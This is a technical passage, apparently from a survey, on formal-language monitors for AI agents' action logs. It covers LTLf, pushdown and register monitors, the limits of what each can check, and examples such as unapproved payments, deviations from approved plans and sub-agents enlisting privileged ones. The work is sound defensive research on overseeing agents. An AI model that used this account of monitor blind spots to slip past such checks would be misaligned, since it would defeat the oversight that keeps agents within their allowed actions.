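| Satisfied | Contains every sequence | F *approve* after *approve* |

A monitor for the car-door robot needs to distinguish between the two undecided verdicts. With only three verdicts, it would give the same undecided verdict before the robot starts and while the person is standing in the road.

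De Giacomo and colleagues also write rules about the verdicts on other rules. For example, a company could require an assistant that violates the payment rule to ask the manager for a review before the run ends. Such a compensation rule is still regular, since the automaton for the payment rule already shows when the violation occurs.

### What finite memory costs

Like Osogami's limit on actions, a limit of n payments takes n + 1 states plus a rejecting state. The formula also grows with n. For example, the formula for at most two payments is ¬F(*pay* ∧ X F(*pay* ∧ X F *pay*)), and each further payment allowed adds another level of nesting. With a limit of 1,000 payments, a program needs only 10 bits of memory, because it stores the current state rather than a table of all 1,002 states.

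Independent flags multiply the number of states, as unrelated rules do. If an agent must run k different checks, in any order, before it publishes a program, the monitor needs one flag for each check and 2ᵏ states for all their combinations. With 20 checks, there are 1,048,576 states, although the monitor can store the flags in only 20 bits and the formula, F *check₁* ∧ … ∧ F *check₂₀*, fits on a few lines.

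For some formulas the growth is much worse. Suppose the manager issues release codes of d binary digits, the log records them digit by digit, and the assistant must end its run by entering one of the issued codes. An LTLf formula can state this requirement by comparing the digits one position at a time, and its length grows roughly with the square of d. A deterministic automaton, however, needs a different state for each set of codes the manager might have issued, because each set permits different endings. There are 2ᵈ possible codes, and therefore 2 to the power of 2ᵈ possible sets. With five digits, there are 32 codes and about 4.3 billion sets.

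According to *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), the number of states never needs to grow more than doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. An automaton that is equivalent to the formula and may guess needs at most exponentially many states, and removing the guessing can add a second exponential. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) proves, however, that if a formula has to hold for every prefix of a run, even an automaton that guesses can need doubly exponentially many states.

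Formulas that refer only to the past need smaller automata, with at most exponentially many states. A monitor can store one bit for each part of such a formula and update the bits from their previous values and the new action. For the payment rule, the only part it has to remember is ¬*pay* S *approve*. The bit for this part becomes 1 at an approval, becomes 0 at a payment and otherwise stays the same, and a payment is allowed only if the bit was 1 just before it. Past formulas can express the same conditions as LTLf, but some conditions need a far longer formula. For example, the automaton for the release-code rule is so large that any past formula for the rule must be exponentially long in d.

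These worst cases seem to be uncommon in practice. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart built monitors for a collection of real specifications that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues had gathered in the 1990s. For almost all of the LTL formulas in the collection, the monitor had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. The collection predates language-model agents, but the Declare patterns in the table above come from its recurring patterns.

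A monitor can be smaller still if it is allowed to miss some violations. Diekert and colleagues give a condition in which a run must begin with exactly n a's followed by *ba*, and must never contain two b's in a row. Any automaton that accepts exactly the permitted runs needs more than n states. A three-state monitor can detect two b's in a row, but not a wrong number of a's at the beginning.

### What temporal logic cannot express

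LTL can count up to any fixed limit, but it cannot express every regular condition. Pierre Wolper published the standard example in the early 1980s. Applied to an agent, it could require every second step to be a status report, while also allowing reports at other steps. An automaton for this rule needs only three states. It alternates between "odd step next" and "even step next", and moves to a rejecting state if an even step is not a report.

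The obvious formulas for this rule do not work. A formula that requires a report at step 2, and another report two steps after each one, is too strict. If the agent also sends a voluntary report at step 1, it must then report at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on, which the rule does not require. A formula that requires a report in at least one of any two neighbouring steps is too weak, because it accepts an agent that reports only at the odd steps.

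No other LTL formula expresses the rule either. A run of n reports followed by one action that is not a report obeys the rule exactly if n is even, so the correct verdict changes each time n grows by one. But for any LTL formula, once a block has been repeated enough times, repeating it once more never changes the verdict. Regular languages with this property are called counter-free. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a version of this test for infinite traces, where it also identifies exactly the regular conditions that LTL can express.

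The difficulty arises only because the agent may send extra reports. If reports were forbidden at odd steps, each action would show whether its step was odd or even, and an LTLf formula could require reports and other actions to alternate. With extra reports allowed, a report can occur at any step, so the monitor has to keep track of whether the step is odd or even.

For agents, the same problem can arise with switches. Suppose a tool has a single *toggle* command that turns maintenance mode on and off, and the agent must leave the mode off at the end. A run is then correct if it contains an even number of toggles. Brafman and colleagues note that LTLf cannot express the simplest condition of this kind, that a trace have an even number of steps. A labeller that recorded *on* and *off* as separate actions would solve the problem here, because the formula G(*on* → F *off*) would then be enough.

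There is some evidence that ordinary procedures seldom need this kind of counting. Barbaro and colleagues proved that LTLf can express the set of permitted runs of a workflow net, a common type of business-process diagram, if each place in the diagram can hold at most one token and every case can finish properly. The proof treats every transition as its own symbol, so it does not cover logs in which different transitions share a name, as the two uses of *toggle* do.

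Those who need the full class of regular languages can use linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which combines LTLf with regular expressions. It has two main operators. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ holds if some stretch of the trace, starting at the current step, matches the regular expression ρ and φ holds at the point where it ends. The formula [ρ]φ holds if φ is true at the end of every such stretch. The rule about status reports becomes

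[*true*; (*true*; *true*)∗](*report* ∨ *end*)

The expression in square brackets matches any odd number of steps. After each such stretch, the next step must be a report unless the trace has ended. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that LDLf is more expressive than LTLf but has the same computational complexity.

Other notations are equally expressive. Wolper extended LTL with operators defined by regular grammars, and *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2021) replaces the regular expressions in LDLf with automata. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train learning agents under safety constraints and specify each constraint without a logic, as a finite automaton that recognises its bad prefixes. Such automata can express every regular safety property, including the rule about status reports, but the person who writes the rule has to think in states and transitions.

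## Theory: counting and nesting with context-free languages

### Never close more than has been opened

Some ordinary rules cannot be expressed as regular languages. Suppose the office assistant may have any number of suppliers' records open at once, and the log shows only *open* and *close*, without the supplier's name. At minimum, the assistant must never close more records than it has opened.

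After i openings in a row, the assistant may close i records, but not i + 1. In terms of residual sets,

closeⁱ ∈ R(openⁱ), but closeⁱ⁺¹ ∉ R(openⁱ).

If j is greater than i, R(openʲ) contains closeⁱ⁺¹ and R(openⁱ) does not, so the two sets differ. There are therefore infinitely many residual sets, and by the Myhill–Nerode theorem no finite-state machine can check the rule.

For example, a monitor with 100 states must reach the same state after two different numbers of openings from 0 to 100, because there are 101 such numbers. If these are 40 and 70, and 41 closings follow, the monitor gives the same verdict on both runs, although only the first has broken the rule.

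The monitor only has to track how many records are currently open. For example, the same continuations are permitted after *open open close* as after *open*. One counter is therefore enough. The monitor adds one at every *open*, subtracts one at every *close*, and reports a violation if the assistant closes a record when the counter is at zero.

The rule is a safety property, and it permits the trace *open open*, which leaves two records open. If the company also wants every record closed at the end, it needs a completion condition requiring the run to contain as many closings as openings. The same counter can check this condition if it is allowed to go below zero. Neither requirement implies the other, since *open open* satisfies only the safety property and *close open* satisfies only the completion condition. The first action of *close open* breaks the rule by closing a record that was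 never open.

The two conditions also differ in what a monitor can report during the run. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) requires a monitor to base each verdict on a finite part of the trace and never take a verdict back. Such a monitor can report a surplus *close* as soon as it happens. It can never give a verdict on the completion condition alone, because further actions can balance any history and can also unbalance it again.

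### Permissions that must be given up in reverse order

A counter records how many items are open, but not the order in which the agent opened them. Suppose the assistant can take two kinds of permission, one for the personnel files and one for the bank account, and takes each new permission for a task inside the previous one. It should give the permissions up in reverse order, so that no inner task outlasts the task that contains it. Transactions follow the same pattern, since a transaction may complete only after all the transactions inside it have finished, as Decker, Leucker and Thoma note in *Impartiality and Anticipation for Monitoring of Visibly Context-free Properties*.

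A machine with a stack can check this. At every *take*, it puts the kind of permission on top of the stack. At every *drop*, it compares the kind with the top entry, removes the entry if they match and reports a violation if they don't. Other actions leave the stack unchanged. Here is a run in which the assistant makes a mistake at the sixth step:

| Step | Action | Stack afterwards, top entry first |
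|---|---|---|
| 1 | *take files* | files |
| 2 | *take bank* | bank, files |
| 3 | *pay* | bank, files |
| 4 | *take files* | files, bank, files |
| 5 | *drop files* | bank, files |
| 6 | *drop files* | Violation, because the top entry is "bank" |

Two separate counters, one for each kind of permission, would not have detected the violation. The assistant holds one permission of each kind before the sixth step, so dropping either one leaves both counters at zero or above.

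No other way of using a single counter works either. After n *take* actions there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of kinds, and each requires a different order of drops. A counter that changes by at most one per action has only n + 1 possible values after those n actions. For n = 20, that is 21 values for 1,048,576 sequences, and adding a fixed number of states is not enough to distinguish all the sequences as n grows.

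Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* that a machine with two or more counters can in principle simulate a stack, because it is as powerful as a Turing machine. But this doesn't save memory, because the counters end up storing the whole stack as large numbers. For a language very similar to the permission rule, in which the second half of a word must mirror the first, the paper shows that the number of combinations of counter values grows exponentially with the length of the word.

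Retracing a path poses the same problem. Varricchione and colleagues, who use stack machines to train agents, describe an agent that walks through a maze to a treasure and must return to the exit by the same path. With u, d, l and r for moves up, down, left and right, t for the treasure and x for the exit, the permitted traces have this grammar:

S → P x

P → u P d | d P u | l P r | r P l | t

One derivation runs S ⇒ P x ⇒ u P d x ⇒ u r P l d x ⇒ u r t l d x. Each use of a rule for P, except the last, adds a move on the way out and the opposite move on the way back. A stack machine stores each move until it reads t. It then removes one stored move for each new move and checks that the two are opposites. A search-and-rescue robot would have to retrace its moves in this way if the only route it knew to be safe was the one it had taken, and so would a coding agent that must undo a series of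 configuration changes in reverse order.

### Monitors that never guess

In the maze, the treasure marks the point where the machine must stop storing moves and start removing them. Without such a mark in the log, the language would still be context-free, but the machine would have to guess the turning point, as it does with palindromes. An auditor with the complete log could find the turning point by halving the length of the path. A monitor that reads the log during the run can't do this, because the final length isn't known yet. It would have to keep a separate stack for every step at which the agent might have turned back, so its work per action could grow with the length of the run. For this reason, Decker and colleagues convert their monitors into deterministic machines before using them.

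No such conversion exists for context-free languages in general, but Alur and Madhusudan (2005), in *Visibly Pushdown Languages*, identified a large class for which one always exists. They divide the alphabet in advance into calls, returns and local actions. The machine must add one entry to the stack at a call, remove one at a return unless the stack is empty, and leave the stack unchanged at a local action. It can still choose which state to enter and which entry to add, but the actions alone determine the stack's height. A language is visibly pushdown, for a given division of the alphabet, if such a machine recognises it.

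The permission rule fits this definition if we treat *take* actions as calls, *drop* actions as returns and all other actions as local. The rule against closing more records than the assistant has opened also fits. Every regular language is visibly pushdown for any division of the alphabet, since the machine can ignore what is on its stack.

Here a deterministic machine can follow all the guesses on one stack, because they all lead to stacks of the same height. For the stretch of the trace since the last unreturned call, it records which starting states could have led to which current states. When the call returns, the machine combines this summary with the one on top of the stack. This conversion can turn a guessing machine with n states into a deterministic one with up to about 2^(n²) states. But the permission rule needs no conversion, because its machine never guesses.

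The maze language is deterministic but not visibly pushdown, because the move *up* has to add a stack entry on the way out and remove one on the way back, and no fixed division of the alphabet allows both. A labeller that recorded outward and return moves as different symbols would solve the problem. Alur and Madhusudan prove that such relabelling always works in principle, since any context-free language becomes visibly pushdown if each symbol is also marked with the machine's stack action at that point. In practice, the labeller has to be able to determine that action from the run.

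They also give the set of words with equally many a's and b's, in any order, as an example that is not visibly pushdown under any division of the alphabet. The completion condition has this form without the rule against surplus closings. Either openings or closings could then be in surplus, so *close* would sometimes have to add a stack entry and sometimes remove one. Combined with the safety property, the condition becomes visibly pushdown, because closings can never outnumber openings at any point.

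### Proving that every run complies

A monitor judges one run at a time, but before deployment a company may want to prove that no possible run of the agent breaks the rule. If A is the set of traces the agent can produce and P is the set of permitted traces, this means proving that A ⊆ P, or equivalently that A and the complement of P have no trace in common.

If the agent is a finite-state machine and P is a deterministic context-free language, a program can always determine whether the agent can violate P. It first builds a stack machine for the complement of P, which is possible because the complement of a deterministic context-free language is also one. It then combines this machine with the agent's automaton, running the two in parallel, to form a larger stack machine that accepts exactly the agent's violations. Finally, it tests whether the larger machine accepts any sequence, which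 takes polynomial time.

The first step fails for context-free conditions in general, because the complement of a context-free language need not be context-free. No other method works for all of them either. If an agent may perform any sequence of actions, then A = Σ∗ and the question is whether P contains every sequence, which no program can decide for every context-free P. Kuske, Winter and Zimmermann (2026) cite this argument in *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties* to explain why checking even finite-state systems against context-free conditions is undecidable.

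The model of an agent that can call itself, or start sub-agents that start further sub-agents, needs a stack. Even deterministic context-free conditions are then too general to check against the model, since the checking program would have to run two unrelated stacks at once. Visibly pushdown machines avoid this if the agent and the condition use the same symbols to add stack entries and the same symbols to remove them. Both machines then add and remove entries at the same steps, so a single stack can hold pairs of entries, one for each machine.

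| Model of the agent | Condition | Can a program always decide whether every run complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state | Any context-free language | No |
| Finite-state | Deterministic context-free | Yes |
| Pushdown | Deterministic context-free | No |
| Visibly pushdown | Visibly pushdown, with the same division | Yes, the problem is EXPTIME-complete |

An EXPTIME-complete problem can be solved in exponential time and is at least as hard as every other problem that can be. Alur and Madhusudan point out that the time grows exponentially only with the size of the condition, which is usually short, and polynomially with the size of the agent's model. *Complexity of Input-Driven Pushdown Automata*, a survey that uses an older name for the same machines, reports that polynomial time is enough if both machines are deterministic.

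These results require a model of the agent as an automaton, but no automaton of manageable size is readily available for a language model. A verifier can instead model the program around the language model, including its tools and permissions, and assume that the language model may choose any action the program allows. If every run of the verifier's model complies, so does every run of the real agent. Because the verifier's model can include runs that the real agent would never produce, the verifier may report violations that the agent would never commit.

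Undecidability also does not prevent checking individual runs, because it is always decidable whether a finished trace belongs to a given context-free language. A monitor can detect every bad prefix of a context-free condition by testing whether the residual set is empty. But it cannot always determine whether the residual set contains every sequence, which would mean that the agent can no longer break the rule.

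### Formulas about calls and returns

Few people would want to write their rules as stack machines. Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan, in *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns*, extended LTL into a logic called CaRet, which describes traces with calls and returns. A call starts a module, such as a procedure or, in an agent's log, a tool or a sub-agent, and the matching return ends it. CaRet keeps the operators of LTL and adds versions that move through the trace in two other ways:

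- The abstract next step, written Xᵃ here, skips what happens inside other modules. From a call, it leads directly to the matching return.
- The caller of a step is the most recent call that has not yet returned. Moving from caller to caller leads outwards through all the modules that are still running.

The requirement that every call must return becomes G(*call* → Xᵃ *return*). If the log also records at every step whether maintenance mode is off, then

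G((*call* ∧ *off*) → Xᵃ *off*)

requires each module that starts with the mode off to leave it off when it returns. LTL cannot express this rule for nested calls, because it has no way of finding the return that belongs to a given call.

The caller operators allow rules about who is behind an action. With Uᶜ for an "until" that moves outwards from caller to caller, the formula

G(*call pay* → (¬*call plugin* Uᶜ *call approved task*))

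permits the payment tool only inside an approved task, with no plugin between the two. Alur and colleagues also mention rules under which every module in the chain of callers must have the necessary privilege before a critical procedure may start. Applied to agents, a rule of this kind would stop a sub-agent without access to the bank account from getting a more privileged one to make a payment for it.

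Checking a recursive program against a CaRet formula is EXPTIME-complete, no harder than checking it against an LTL formula. Every condition that CaRet can express is visibly pushdown, but CaRet cannot express some visibly pushdown conditions, just as LTL cannot express some regular ones.

CaRet was designed for infinite traces. To evaluate runs still in progress, Decker and colleagues use four verdicts similar to those for LTLf. For example, the rule that every call must return is violated for now while a call has yet to return. Their monitor, which covers the forward-looking operators, is a stack machine that outputs a verdict after every action. Progression also works for CaRet, but the remaining formula can take an unlimited number of forms because it has to encode everything that would otherwise be on the stack.

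*Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Roşu, Chen and Ball, 2007) describes particularly simple monitors for ptCaRet, a version of CaRet whose temporal operators refer only to the past. Each monitor has one bit for each ordinary temporal operator in the formula, as monitors for past formulas of LTL do. It also has a stack. When a procedure begins, the monitor pushes a group of bits onto the stack, one for each abstract operator, and it pops that group when the procedure ends.

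Suppose that any sub-agent that copies a confidential file must delete the copy before it returns. One bit per running sub-agent is enough to record whether a copy still exists. When a sub-agent starts another, the monitor puts the outer sub-agent's bit on the stack and starts a new bit at 0. When the inner sub-agent returns, the monitor checks that the inner sub-agent's bit is 0 and takes the outer one's bit back from the stack. Thirty nested sub-agents therefore require 30 bits.

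### Call trees between microservices

Visibly pushdown machines have also been used in software that resembles a system of agents and sub-agents. Many large web applications consist of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. The usual tools control only which service may call which. *SafeTree* (Grewal, Godfrey and Hsu, 2025) aims to control the whole tree of calls that a single request sets off. In its main example, a hospital's service for medical tests must call a service that removes the patient's identity before it calls the external laboratory. A rule about pairs of services cannot express this requirement, because each call is allowed on its own.

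SafeTree treats each request as a call and each response as a return. A compiler turns the policy into a deterministic visibly pushdown machine, which runs without a central monitor. Each service already has a proxy, a program through which all its network traffic passes. When a request arrives, the proxy reads the machine's current state from a header in the request, writes the new state into the header and keeps the new stack entry in its own memory. When the matching response passes through the same proxy, the proxy retrieves the entry and makes the return step. The stack is spread over the network, with one entry at the proxy of each service that has not yet responded. The services' code can stay the same as long as it copies the header from incoming to outgoing requests, as many services already do to trace errors.

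The overhead was small. Grewal and colleagues tested nine policies on a hospital application they had written, and three also on a hotel booking benchmark. The machines had 6 to 38 states, so six bits in the header were always enough. Each policy added 0.2 to 1.1 milliseconds to a request, and four copies of one policy together added about 0.7 milliseconds. On artificial call trees with up to 1,365 nodes, the delay grew in proportion to the size of the tree, at an average of 0.082 milliseconds per call.

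All of this took place on one machine. The prototype only logs violations after the whole call tree has finished, although Grewal and colleagues explain how it could stop some requests earlier. Three of the nine policies constrain only the order of calls and make little use of the tree. The study therefore shows that people can state useful conditions of this kind and check them with little overhead on real infrastructure, but not that companies already rely on them.

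A more serious limitation for agents is that SafeTree assumes a service waits for each response before it continues. An agent that starts several sub-agents in parallel may receive their results in any order, and its calls and returns then no longer nest.

Policy languages for agents can also start from regular expressions, which are simpler than context-free grammars but by themselves can describe nesting only up to a fixed depth. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that checks every tool call against regular expressions. It extends them with variables for the data in the calls and with placeholders that expand into further policies during the run.

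### The objection that every run is finite

Since every real run ends and every computer has limited memory, a fixed depth is mathematically enough. If no run has more than d items open at once, the permitted traces form a regular language. The automaton for one kind of item is also small, with 32 states for at most 30 open records.

With two kinds of item, as in the permission rule, the automaton needs a state for every possible stack. Varricchione and colleagues give the general formula, which for two kinds and a depth of up to 30 yields

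1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2³⁰ = 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647.

No construction can merge these states, because each stack requires a different order of drops and so has its own residual set. Allowing one more level doubles the number of states. A stack machine for the same rule needs only a few instructions and a stack of 30 two-valued cells.

The running monitor saves no memory this way. The contents of the 30 cells, together with the number of cells in use, fit into 31 bits, and so does the number of the current state in the large automaton. What the stack reduces is the size of the rule itself. A tool that writes the automaton out as a table, or a verifier that goes through its states one by one, has to handle two billion of them. (An auditor who can reread a finished log needs even less memory than the monitor. According to *Complexity of Input-Driven Pushdown Automata*, an amount proportional to the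 logarithm of the log's length is enough for any visibly pushdown language.)

The objection has more force when nesting is shallow. Grewal and colleagues cite data from Alibaba showing that call trees in its microservices had a median depth of about 4. There are only 31 possible stacks up to that depth with two kinds of item, and 11,111 with ten, which an ordinary automaton can handle easily.

Agents that call other agents may nest more deeply. *LACUNA* (2026) is a programming system in which a language model fills in missing code. The generated code can call the model again, and nothing in the program limits how often this repeats, so the system tracks the depth while it runs and stops at a configurable maximum. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) attaches a limit n to each agent call, and the code that the call generates may contain agent calls only up to depth n − 1.

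Both designs limit the depth, but the limit is a setting that someone may change. A finite automaton built for 30 levels has no correct state for the 31st, so it must either reject a harmless run or fail to record everything that is still open. The stack machine uses the same rule at any depth and only needs more space for its stack as the depth grows.

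## Theory: matching order and several counts with context-sensitive languages

A stack returns its entries in reverse order. This suits permissions that an agent must give up starting with the most recent, but not plans, which an agent should carry out starting with the first step.

### Following an approved plan

Suppose a coding agent writes a list of database commands, a person approves the list, and the agent may then run only those commands, in that order. Two kinds of command, a and b, are enough to show the difficulty. The log contains the plan w, the symbol # for the approval, and the sequence v of commands the agent has run so far. The rule permits w#v if v is a prefix of w. For example, it permits aab#aa, but aab#ab breaks it at the last step. It also permits a plan without #, because the agent may still be writing it. The rule is therefore a safety property.

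No context-free grammar generates the permitted traces. The proof uses the pumping lemma, which holds because a grammar has only finitely many auxiliary symbols. In the derivation of a long enough word, some auxiliary symbol must produce a string that contains the same symbol again, and the derivation can go through this loop any number of times or skip it. Every context-free language therefore has a number n such that each of its words with at least n symbols splits into five parts, x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, for which

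x₁x₂ⁱx₃x₄ⁱx₅ is in the language for every i ≥ 0.

The parts x₂ and x₄ are not both empty, and x₂x₃x₄ has at most n symbols.

Now assume that the permitted traces form a context-free language, and split the trace aⁿbⁿ#aⁿbⁿ in this way. Wherever x₂ and x₄ lie, repeating them or leaving them out produces a forbidden trace:

| Position of x₂ and x₄ | Change | Why the new trace breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
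| One of them contains # | Repeat both | It contains # twice |
| All their symbols come before # | Leave both out | The plan has fewer than 2n commands, but the agent runs 2n |
| All their symbols come after # | Repeat both | The agent runs more than the 2n commands in the plan |
| x₂ has symbols before # and x₄ has symbols after it | Repeat both | Since x₂x₃x₄ is short, x₄ contains only a's. The agent now starts with more than n a's, but the plan has only n before its first b |

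The assumption is therefore false. The same trace proves that no context-free grammar can express the stricter rule that the agent must finish the plan (v = w).

The difficulty comes from the order. If we draw a line from each planned command to its execution, the lines cross, whereas lines between nested calls and their returns do not. Listing the plan backwards in the log would remove the problem, because the first command would then be on top of the stack when the approval arrived.

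If the plan is in its normal order, a monitor can use a queue. It adds each planned command to the back. After the approval, it compares each command the agent runs with the planned command at the front, and removes the planned command if they match. This takes constant work per action, and the monitor detects a wrong command immediately.

### Two counts at once

The payment rule in the section on finite memory did not let approvals accumulate. Suppose the company now allows the manager to approve payments in advance, and the assistant records every incoming invoice with the action *log*. The assistant must never pay more invoices than the manager has approved, and the manager must never approve more than the assistant has logged. At every point in the run,

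number of *log* ≥ number of *approve* ≥ number of *pay*.

Let a, b and c stand for the three actions. For traces of the form aⁱbʲcᵏ, in which all the logging comes first and all the payments come last, the rule requires i ≥ j ≥ k. If the rule were context-free, the set of traces of this form that satisfy it would be context-free too, because intersecting a context-free language with a regular one, here a∗b∗c∗, always gives a context-free language.

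But the restricted set does not satisfy the pumping lemma. In aⁿbⁿcⁿ, x₂x₃x₄ is too short to contain both an a and a c. If x₂ or x₄ contains an a, removing both produces a trace with fewer a's than c's. If neither contains an a, repeating both produces a trace with more b's or more c's than a's.

Two counters are enough to monitor the rule. One holds the number of logged invoices awaiting approval, and the other the number of unused approvals. After *log log approve pay*, the counters are at one and zero, so another *pay* would violate the rule.

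### Why conjunctions leave the class

Each half of the three-count rule needs only one counter and is context-free, like the rule against closing more records than the assistant has opened, but the conjunction of the two halves is not context-free. The general reason, as *A toolbox for left-orders of low complexity* (2025) explains, is that running two stack machines at once would take a second stack. Visibly pushdown machines avoid this problem only if both rules treat each action in the same way. Here, *approve* has to remove an entry for one half and add an entry for the other.

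A safety policy is usually a conjunction of rules, since the agent has to obey all of them at once. Any number of regular rules together are still regular. *Word Subtraction Games* (2026) notes that the union of two context-free languages is context-free, and so is the intersection of a context-free language with a regular one, but the intersection of two context-free languages may not be. A company can therefore add any number of regular rules to one context-free rule and the policy will still be context-free, but adding a second context-free rule may change that.

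Adding context-free rules to a conjunction can let it express requirements that fewer rules cannot. Suppose an office logs n₁ invoices of one kind, n₂ of another and so on up to kind d, and must then pay the same numbers in the same order of kinds. A conjunction of d context-free rules, one for each kind, can express this requirement. Liu and Weiner argued in 1973 that no conjunction of d − 1 context-free rules can, as Yamakami (2021) recounts in *Intersection and Union Hierarchies of Deterministic Context-Free Languages and Pumping Lemmas*. *Groups with poly-context-free word problem* (2011) points out problems in their argument and gives a new proof.

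Yamakami also reports Wotschke's result that no finite number of deterministic context-free rules can together express the set of words wcw, in which the same sequence stands before and after a marker. The same limit applies to the approved-plan rule. If every plan ends with a special command *done*, then the permitted traces in which the agent has run *done* are exactly those that contain the whole plan twice.

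### A middle class

Both rules are context-sensitive, because a machine can check them by going back and forth over the trace and crossing out matching symbols. But they use little of that class's power. According to *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019), linguists place the mildly context-sensitive grammars, which Joshi described in 1985, between context-free and context-sensitive grammars. This middle level supposedly covers all natural languages.

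*Geometric Characterization of Context-Free Intersections via the Inner Segment Dichotomy* (2026) describes one version, in which an auxiliary symbol can produce several separate strings at once. The largest number of strings per symbol is the grammar's fan-out. Fan-out 1 gives the context-free languages, and fan-out 2 is enough for the approved-plan rule. The grammar builds a pair (x, y), in which x is the plan and y is the part the agent has run:

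1. Start with (ε, ε).
2. Replace (x, y) with (xa, ya) or (xb, yb), any number of times.
3. Replace (x, y) with (xa, y) or (xb, y), any number of times.
4. Finish with x#y.

For example, (ε, ε) ⇒ (a, a) ⇒ (aa, aa) ⇒ (aab, aa) ⇒ aab#aa. A similar grammar generates the traces aⁱbʲcᵏ with i ≥ j ≥ k. It first replaces (x, y) with (axb, yc), then with (axb, y), then with (ax, y), each any number of times, and finishes with xy.

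A program can check any trace against a fixed grammar of this kind in polynomial time, although the exponent rises with the fan-out. However, *Geometric Characterization of Context-Free Intersections via the Inner Segment Dichotomy* leaves open whether a conjunction of two context-free rules always has a grammar of limited fan-out, even when the number of independent families of crossing lines is limited.

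### The cost of the class and the cost of a rule

In general, context-sensitive conditions can take a lot of computation to check. Deciding whether a trace belongs to a given context-sensitive language is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. All known general methods can take exponential time. A tape with 100 cells and two possible symbols per cell has 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents, about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

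No algorithm can decide, for every context-sensitive language, whether it contains any words. For any Turing machine, a linear bounded automaton can accept exactly the complete, step-by-step records of runs in which that machine halts. The automaton therefore accepts some input if and only if the Turing machine halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every machine.

No general method recognises the bad prefixes of context-sensitive conditions, because a monitor would have to determine whether a residual set is empty, which is undecidable for context-sensitive languages. The approved-plan rule and the three-count rule avoid this problem because they are safety properties and permit every prefix of a permitted trace. A history is therefore a bad prefix exactly when it breaks the rule. A monitor can check this in constant time per action, using the queue for the first rule and the two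 counters for the second.

Proving in advance that an agent complies is also undecidable for the class as a whole, even for finite-state agents. For the three-count rule it is easy. If A is the set of traces the agent can produce, and P₁ and P₂ are the sets that the two halves permit, then

A ⊆ P₁ ∩ P₂ ⟺ A ⊆ P₁ and A ⊆ P₂.

Both halves are deterministic context-free, so a program can check them one after the other with the method from the previous section. Their conjunction is not deterministic context-free, but verifying it takes only one more check.

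The approved-plan rule needs a different method, which checks for violations because they form a context-free language even though the permitted traces do not. A stack machine can guess which command the agent will get wrong, store the planned command at that position, and use the stack to find the same position after the approval. A program can then combine this machine with a finite-state model of the agent and test whether the model allows any violation.

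But this check has limited practical value, because a finite-state model cannot store plans of arbitrary length. Modeling an agent that follows such plans correctly requires a queue, and a finite-state machine with an unlimited queue is as powerful as a Turing machine, so verification becomes undecidable again. Limiting the length of plans avoids this problem.

### Ranking monitors by their registers

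The permission rule from the previous section is context-free and the three-count rule is not, but a monitor needs far more memory for the permission rule. A stack of up to 1,000 entries takes 1,001 bits, just as one of up to 30 entries took 31. For sequences of up to 1,000 actions, the two counters for the three-count rule have only 251,001 possible combinations of values, which fit into 18 bits.

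The Chomsky hierarchy gives a different order because it classifies grammars, and the machines that recognize some of its language classes may guess or reread the input. A monitor has to read the trace once, without guessing, and keep up with the agent. Henzinger and Saraç (2021), in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, point out that checking one run is easier than verifying all of a system's runs, so they see no need to restrict monitors to finite-state machines.

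*A Theory of Register Monitors* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç, 2018) ranks monitors by their memory instead. A register monitor has a finite number of states and a fixed number of registers, each holding an integer of any size. It can carry out only a limited number of instructions between two actions. In the simplest version, the registers are counters that the monitor can increase by one and compare with each other.

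Ferrère and colleagues prove that for every k ≥ 1, monitors with k + 1 counters can check strictly more safety properties than monitors with k. Their examples are chains like the three-count rule, in which no kind of action may ever outnumber the kind before it. The three-count rule needs three of their counters, one for each kind of action, or two counters that can also go down.

The counting argument used for the permission rule also shows why a single up-and-down counter is not enough here. Take a monitor with 100 states whose counter changes by at most one per action. After up to 1,000 actions, the counter has at most 2,001 possible values, so the monitor can be in at most 200,100 conditions. But it has to distinguish 251,001 histories with different residual sets. A monitor with more states also fails once traces are long enough, because the number of residual sets grows with the square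 of the trace's length, while the number of conditions grows only in proportion to the length.

The rules a monitor can check depend on the instructions it can apply to its registers, as well as on the number of registers. Suppose unused approvals lapse every midnight, so that only approvals since the last midnight count. Ferrère and colleagues prove that a monitor for a rule of this form must be able to reset a counter or copy one counter to another. No fixed number of counters that only go up and down is enough.

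Addition makes registers much more powerful, because a monitor can then store a whole sequence as one number. It starts with 1, doubles the number for each a, and doubles it and adds one for each b, so the plan aab becomes 9. A monitor could encode the plan in one register and the commands the agent runs in another, then compare the two numbers when the agent finishes. Unlike a queue, this method detects a wrong command only at the end.

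With addition, six registers are enough to monitor every computable safety property, meaning every one whose violations some program can eventually confirm. Two registers store the part of the trace that the monitor has not yet processed, and the other four simulate a Turing machine. In practice, however, a register may have to hold a number with as many binary digits as the trace has actions, so six registers can take a lot of memory. The monitor may also report a violation long after it happens, because the simulation can fall behind the agent.

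If a monitor has to report every violation immediately, two registers with addition cannot replace three counters. For some rules, no register monitor can report every violation immediately. For example, Ferrère and colleagues prove that no register monitor can immediately detect every repetition in a sequence of binary keys, even if it can multiply.

Conjunctions are easy to handle in this ranking because a monitor can check two rules by running both register machines side by side, which takes at most the sum of their registers. A monitor with too few registers for exact answers can still be useful. Henzinger and Saraç consider a server with two types of request and a monitor that reports the longest response time for each. Exact answers require four counters, but with three the monitor can report one time exactly and give a lower bound for the other.

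### Assumptions that save counters

A monitor may need fewer counters if something can be assumed about the system. Henzinger and Saraç prove in *Monitorability Under Assumptions* that, for any k, some safety property needs k up-and-down counters in general but only k − ℓ under an assumption that a monitor with ℓ counters could check. Their example for k = 2 and ℓ = 1 is the three-count rule with different labels. If the approval software approves only what the assistant has logged, the monitor just has to compare approvals with payments, which takes one counter.

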